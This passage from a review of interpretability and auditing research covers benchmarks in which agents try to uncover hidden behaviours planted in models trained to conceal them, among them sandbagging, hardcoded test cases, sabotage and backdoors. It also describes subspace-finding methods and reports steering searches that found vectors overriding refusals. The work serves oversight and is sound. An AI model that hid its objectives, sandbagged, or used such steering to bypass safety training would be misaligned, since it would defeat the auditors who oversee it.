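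*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar addition to create an "honest persona" that reviews the model's answers. On a test set in which half the answers exploited a bias, the persona classified 96% correctly. The unmodified Llama classified 72% correctly, and the game's model produced no admissions without the persona. The persona's reviews sometimes named the exact bias. However, the persona is prompted with the kind of fault to look for and reviews one answer at a time, so its task is closer to monitoring than to an open-ended search.

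### Results by tool

A single game is weak evidence of how well these tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or invented citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right.

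| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the agent often ignored the tool or used it badly. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent, which wasted time on faults that the models confessed to but didn't have.

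How well tools that use activations worked depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the best of the five, while SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The tests did not include DAS.

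Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their introspection adapter on the same benchmark and 53% for the next-best tool. But AuditBench itself reports 58.0% for continuing plain text, only about one point below the adapter. All these models are narrow fine-tunes with planted behaviours, which may be easier to audit than faults that arise by themselves.

Other audits show that success depends heavily on the target. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted clinical biases and found biases about race more often than those about gender or age. In a 2025 game about sandbagging, where some models deliberately underperformed on tests, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. By contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified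 all three saboteur models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves.

### Are dictionaries for discovery?

These results bear on Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The case against using SAEs on known concepts is fairly strong. It includes the steering results in the previous section and a study, cited by Peng and colleagues, of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on activations.

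For discovery, they cite work that used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on a headline. These hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers used SAE features to find that people who rated AI answers often preferred toxic ones. Errors also do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the feature. A bad feature then wastes some of their time, whereas a monitor that relied on it would miss cases.

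But these studies could select features using a measure such as clicks or ratings. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no such measure and has to recognise the important feature among many others. On one AuditBench model, which cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

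An SAE can reveal a concept nobody has named, as Peng and colleagues say, but on current evidence it isn't the best tool for doing so. For one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features about AI governance, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, but coming up with the right one is hard. DAS would make the checking more rigorous, though finding the hypothesis would still depend on other tools, perhaps including algorithms that search for subspaces without labels.

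## Subspaces found without labels

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one subspace at a time, from labels that a high-level causal model supplies. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which learns a similar rotation from a large sample of unlabelled activation vectors, without a causal model. NDM divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. An auditor could then examine these one by one, without first guessing what any of them holds.

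### Features that exclude one another

Many features can't be active at the same time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "of". A network can store a group of such features in a few dimensions, because overlapping directions interfere little when only one of them is active. Features that often occur together would interfere if they overlapped, so training tends to put them at right angles. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Such a subspace resembles a causal variable whose possible values are the features in the group.

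They checked this on a toy network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features form two groups of 20, and each group has one active feature in 75% of inputs and none in the rest. After training, the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. The separation was weaker when each group was active in only 25% of inputs, since features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

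### Bringing neighbours closer

To see how activations alone can reveal the groups, imagine a network with three dimensions. One group has three features, which point in different directions in the horizontal plane. The other has two, one pointing up and one down. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group, at varying strengths. The activations lie on three lines when viewed from directly above, but fill an area when viewed from the side.

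The activations (0.50, 0, 0.9) and (0.52, 0, −0.3) share a horizontal feature at almost the same strength. They are only 0.02 apart in the horizontal plane, but about 1.2 apart in the plane of the first and third axes, where points are close only if they match in both groups. With 10,000 points spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.00005 away on a line of length one, but 0.005 away in a unit square. The correct division therefore gives shorter distances to the nearest neighbour.

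NDM multiplies each activation vector h by an orthogonal matrix R, as DAS does, and cuts the resulting list of coordinates into blocks, one for each subspace. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

Loss(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ≠ₙ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₘ)ₛ‖

where N is the number of activations and (Rhₙ)ₛ is the block of activation n that belongs to subspace s. Each block has its own nearest neighbour. Turning the axes within a block leaves all these distances the same, so the loss depends only on the subspaces, just as a swap does.

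There is also a looser justification, which doesn't require exact groups. Short distances to neighbours mean that a block's contents have low entropy (H), a measure of how spread out they are. The total correlation between the blocks is

C = Σₛ H((Rh)ₛ) − H(h)

A rotation can't change the second term, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them more independent of one another.

Gradient descent can't choose the number of blocks or their sizes, so NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates how much information each pair of blocks shares, relative to the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs above a chosen threshold, continues training, and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. In the toy network, it started with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, one for each group. In larger toy networks, the search sometimes got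 stuck and left a few blocks that mixed groups.

### Tests on known circuits

Nobody knows the true groups in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. Four of their five tests come from the names task. The fifth uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. In each test, the source input differs from the base in one piece of information. They swapped the subspaces one at a time and measured how much each swap changed the output. In a good partition, one subspace should account for most of the effect.

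To measure this concentration, they use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the effect of swapping subspace i, and S is the number of subspaces. The score is 0 when all effects are equal. Effects of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give 60/80, or 0.75, the maximum for four subspaces. The maximum rises towards 1 as S grows. In the year test, swapping one subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points. That gives a score of 0.72, and Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 good.

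A very large subspace could score well simply by containing everything. G is therefore also computed with each effect divided by the subspace's number of dimensions, and separately with each effect divided by the subspace's variance. The first five rows of the table use the original effects. The strongest baseline builds subspaces from clusters of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

| Information swapped | NDM | SAE clusters | Random rotation |
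|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Average, original effects | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Average, per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
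| Average, per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Average of all three measures | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

On the original effects, the SAE clusters score higher than NDM in both layer-8 tests and about the same on average. NDM's overall lead comes from the two adjusted measures, which suggests that its subspaces carry the information more compactly. The SAE clusters also have a slightly lower maximum score because they form only seven to nine subspaces per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM.

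These tests rely on swaps, so the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described could affect them. Huang and Hahn argue that this is unlikely, because NDM never trains a subspace to change the output. In the two-dimensional example of the illusion, the misleading diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it carry the same information, so NDM would not divide the plane into those two directions. The same argument should apply to parasite features, which also come from training a map on the output.

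### Working out what each subspace holds

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took one activation and searched about 1.2 million others for ones with similar contents in that subspace. A person then looked for what the matching texts had in common. For the token "a" in "under a different licence", four subspaces after layer 4 each contained different information: the token itself, the previous token "under", a position of about 118 in the text, and the topic of permissions.

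They went through all 11 subspaces at that layer. Five held slightly different information about the most recent tokens, and four held the previous token, repetition, position and topic. They found no clear interpretation for the other two, or for four of the 13 subspaces at layer 9.

Even a subspace with a clear causal role can be hard to interpret this way. At layer 8, one subspace had by far the largest effect on the position signal in the names task. But almost all activations in it point in the same direction, and the most obvious pattern is that they are very large at the end-of-text token. Without the earlier research on the names task, an auditor would have had little reason to connect this subspace with names.

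### Stored knowledge and the prompt

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, for which no equally detailed circuits are known to test against. Each prompt contradicts a fact stored in the model, for example "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from stored knowledge or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Qwen copied from the prompt about 60% of the time.

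The experiment used two kinds of source input. In one, a made-up name replaced both mentions of Planck, so the model had no stored fact to retrieve. In the other, the made-up name replaced only the first mention, so the model could no longer match the name to the false statement. In Qwen's 1,536-dimensional activations, swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the first kind of source made the model copy the prompt every time, while swapping it in from the second kind had no effect. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. With the baseline partitions, the two effects tended to occur together.

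This is evidence that the partition separates two mechanisms, but not that one subspace stores facts and the other stores the prompt. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could instead hold something that helps route the information, such as whether a name has appeared before. They also chose the best of several NDM settings for each model.

The partitions are coarse. In GPT-2, no subspace had fewer than 32 dimensions, although a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, might need far fewer. NDM also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. It could merge a city's country with its continent because each is highly predictive of the other, whereas RAVEL gives methods higher scores for separating such pairs.

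### Learning the causal model as well

NDM finds candidate variables but not how they affect one another. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the whole high-level causal model from a network's activations. They assume that many neurons influence later neurons through a few hidden factors, which would be the variables of the high-level model.

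Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 influence neurons 4, 5 and 6 through two factors. Neuron 1 feeds only the first factor, neuron 3 feeds only the second, and neuron 2 feeds both. The first factor affects neurons 4 and 5, and the second affects neurons 5 and 6. Someone who knew only which neurons influence which could infer the two factors from neuron 1, which affects neurons 4 and 5, and neuron 3, which affects neurons 5 and 6. If neuron 2, which affects all three later neurons, were the only input, a single factor would explain the connections equally well.

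Saulus and colleagues call neurons like 1 and 3 anchors. They prove that the pattern of connections determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order, if every factor has at least one neuron that feeds that factor alone and at least one neuron fed by that factor alone. The analyst doesn't need to know which neurons are the anchors. Learning the connections from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured common cause affects the neurons.

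The factors' values are only partly determined, since any one-to-one recoding works if the later mechanisms change to match. If the factors are linear functions of the neurons, only their scale and zero point are undetermined. The proof also shows that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons. This abstraction is looser than a constructive abstraction because one neuron can contribute to several factors.

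On synthetic systems where the theory predicts recovery up to scale and zero point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In the examples with a comparison, deliberately mixing the factors gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.70. The study's only trained neural networks were five small ones, each with 96 hidden neurons, trained to classify numbers by whether they were divisible by 6. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. Evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker. It scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, while irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

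Saulus and colleagues had to set the number of factors in advance, and they identified the factors by comparing them with concepts they had already thought of. They didn't test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer or apply the method to a language model. *Latent Assembly* (2026) looks for operations inside language models and links those operations across tasks.

### Which differences between partitions matter

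If two searches describe the same activations differently, an explanation based on one may not work with the other. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) divide the coordinates into blocks and consider constructive abstractions in which each block carries one concept. They prove that invertibly recoding each block separately preserves every such abstraction. Rearranging the coordinates does too, as long as the analyst tracks which ones belong to each concept, but any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

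For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two concepts that each take the value 0 or 1. We can replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two differ, and keep y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But the first concept no longer has a block of its own, because setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value.

Some changes that mix blocks are harmless for a particular explanation. Suppose a concept is x₁ XOR x₂, with both x₁ and x₂ in its block, and x₃ is in another block. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ changes both coordinates, but the concept stays the same because the two x₃ terms cancel.

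The theorem extends the first section's result about rotating axes inside a subspace to non-linear recodings. It takes the blocks and the abstraction as given and doesn't show how to find them. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with small autoencoders trained on synthetic data. Of the ten meant to receive edits from a reference model, six didn't reconstruct the data well enough. In the other four, the transferred edits had nearly the intended effects. The researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts and didn't test a language model.

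### A partition is also a global list

An NDM partition is a fixed, global list like a feature dictionary, but it lists subspaces instead of directions. It avoids two of the SAE's problems, because its parts add up exactly to the original activation and each activation has only one description within a given partition. However, there may be many reasonable partitions.

Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings on GPT-2. The number of subspaces per layer ranged from 5 to 19, and the average score from 0.52 to 0.71. Keeping the best settings but collecting activations from a different set of texts lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61. They picked the settings that scored best on the known circuits, so they used knowledge of those circuits to tune a method that otherwise needs no labels. An auditor of a less familiar model would have no such score for choosing settings.

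Zaghw and colleagues note that an older method, independent subspace analysis, can recover independent subspaces, up to their order and the coordinates inside them. But the contents of a language model's subspaces are not independent, since the previous word helps to predict the current one. The partition therefore depends on how much shared information the analyst accepts before merging two blocks. And if activations form a round, bell-shaped cloud in a plane, the data can't determine the axes, because any two perpendicular axes are equally independent.

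Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE features occupied roughly the same subspace in every run, so subspaces may still prove more reproducible than directions. Huang and Hahn's results don't settle this, because they compared their partitions by score rather than by how much the subspaces overlapped. An explanation based on one partition carries over to another if the two differ only in the axes inside each block, but it may not if the blocks themselves differ.

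### Searching for unknown behaviour

Some methods look for directions that have a large effect, without partitioning the space. In 2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced a method now known as MELBO. It adds a vector to an early layer while the model processes a prompt, and trains the vector to change later activations as much as possible. With one prompt, the method found vectors that overrode safety training and others that triggered backdoored behaviour.

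*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* presents a version that needs less compute. The matrix J describes how sensitive a later layer is to small changes in an earlier one, and the method looks for the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖. The resulting vectors steered models more strongly than vectors made by contrasting examples, and about as well as MELBO's. From one prompt about a phishing email, the search found vectors that stopped the model from refusing, and these also worked on some other kinds of harmful request. The search works best on prompts where the model is about equally likely to respond in either of two ways.

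As with other steering vectors, a large effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Many directions can also have much the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports hundreds of perpendicular vectors that all produced similar behaviour. The number of vectors a search returns is therefore a poor measure of how many different behaviours a model has.

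A direction labelled for one concept, such as honesty, can also expose hidden behaviours that the auditor has not named. An agent found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in two groups of AuditBench models with an improved honesty vector from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared with 42–44% without steering.

No unlabelled method in this section has yet found a safety-relevant variable that nobody had proposed. NDM's interpretable subspaces mostly encode tokens, positions and topics, and its main tests use previously described circuits. The steering searches found ways around refusals, which researchers already knew about, and backdoored behaviour in a model built to have it.

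NDM would probably have trouble with a rare trigger. Its loss is an average over activations from ordinary text, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects it. Results from the toy network also suggest that a rarely active group may not get a perpendicular subspace of its own. Even if it did, an auditor would need text that activates the subspace to work out what it means.

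The right text may not be enough, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores each prompt without having to trigger the hidden behaviour, and tests this on backdoors planted in Qwen2.5-7B. One backdoor makes the model turn romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable, which a careless reader of the replies could mistake for ordinary sycophancy.
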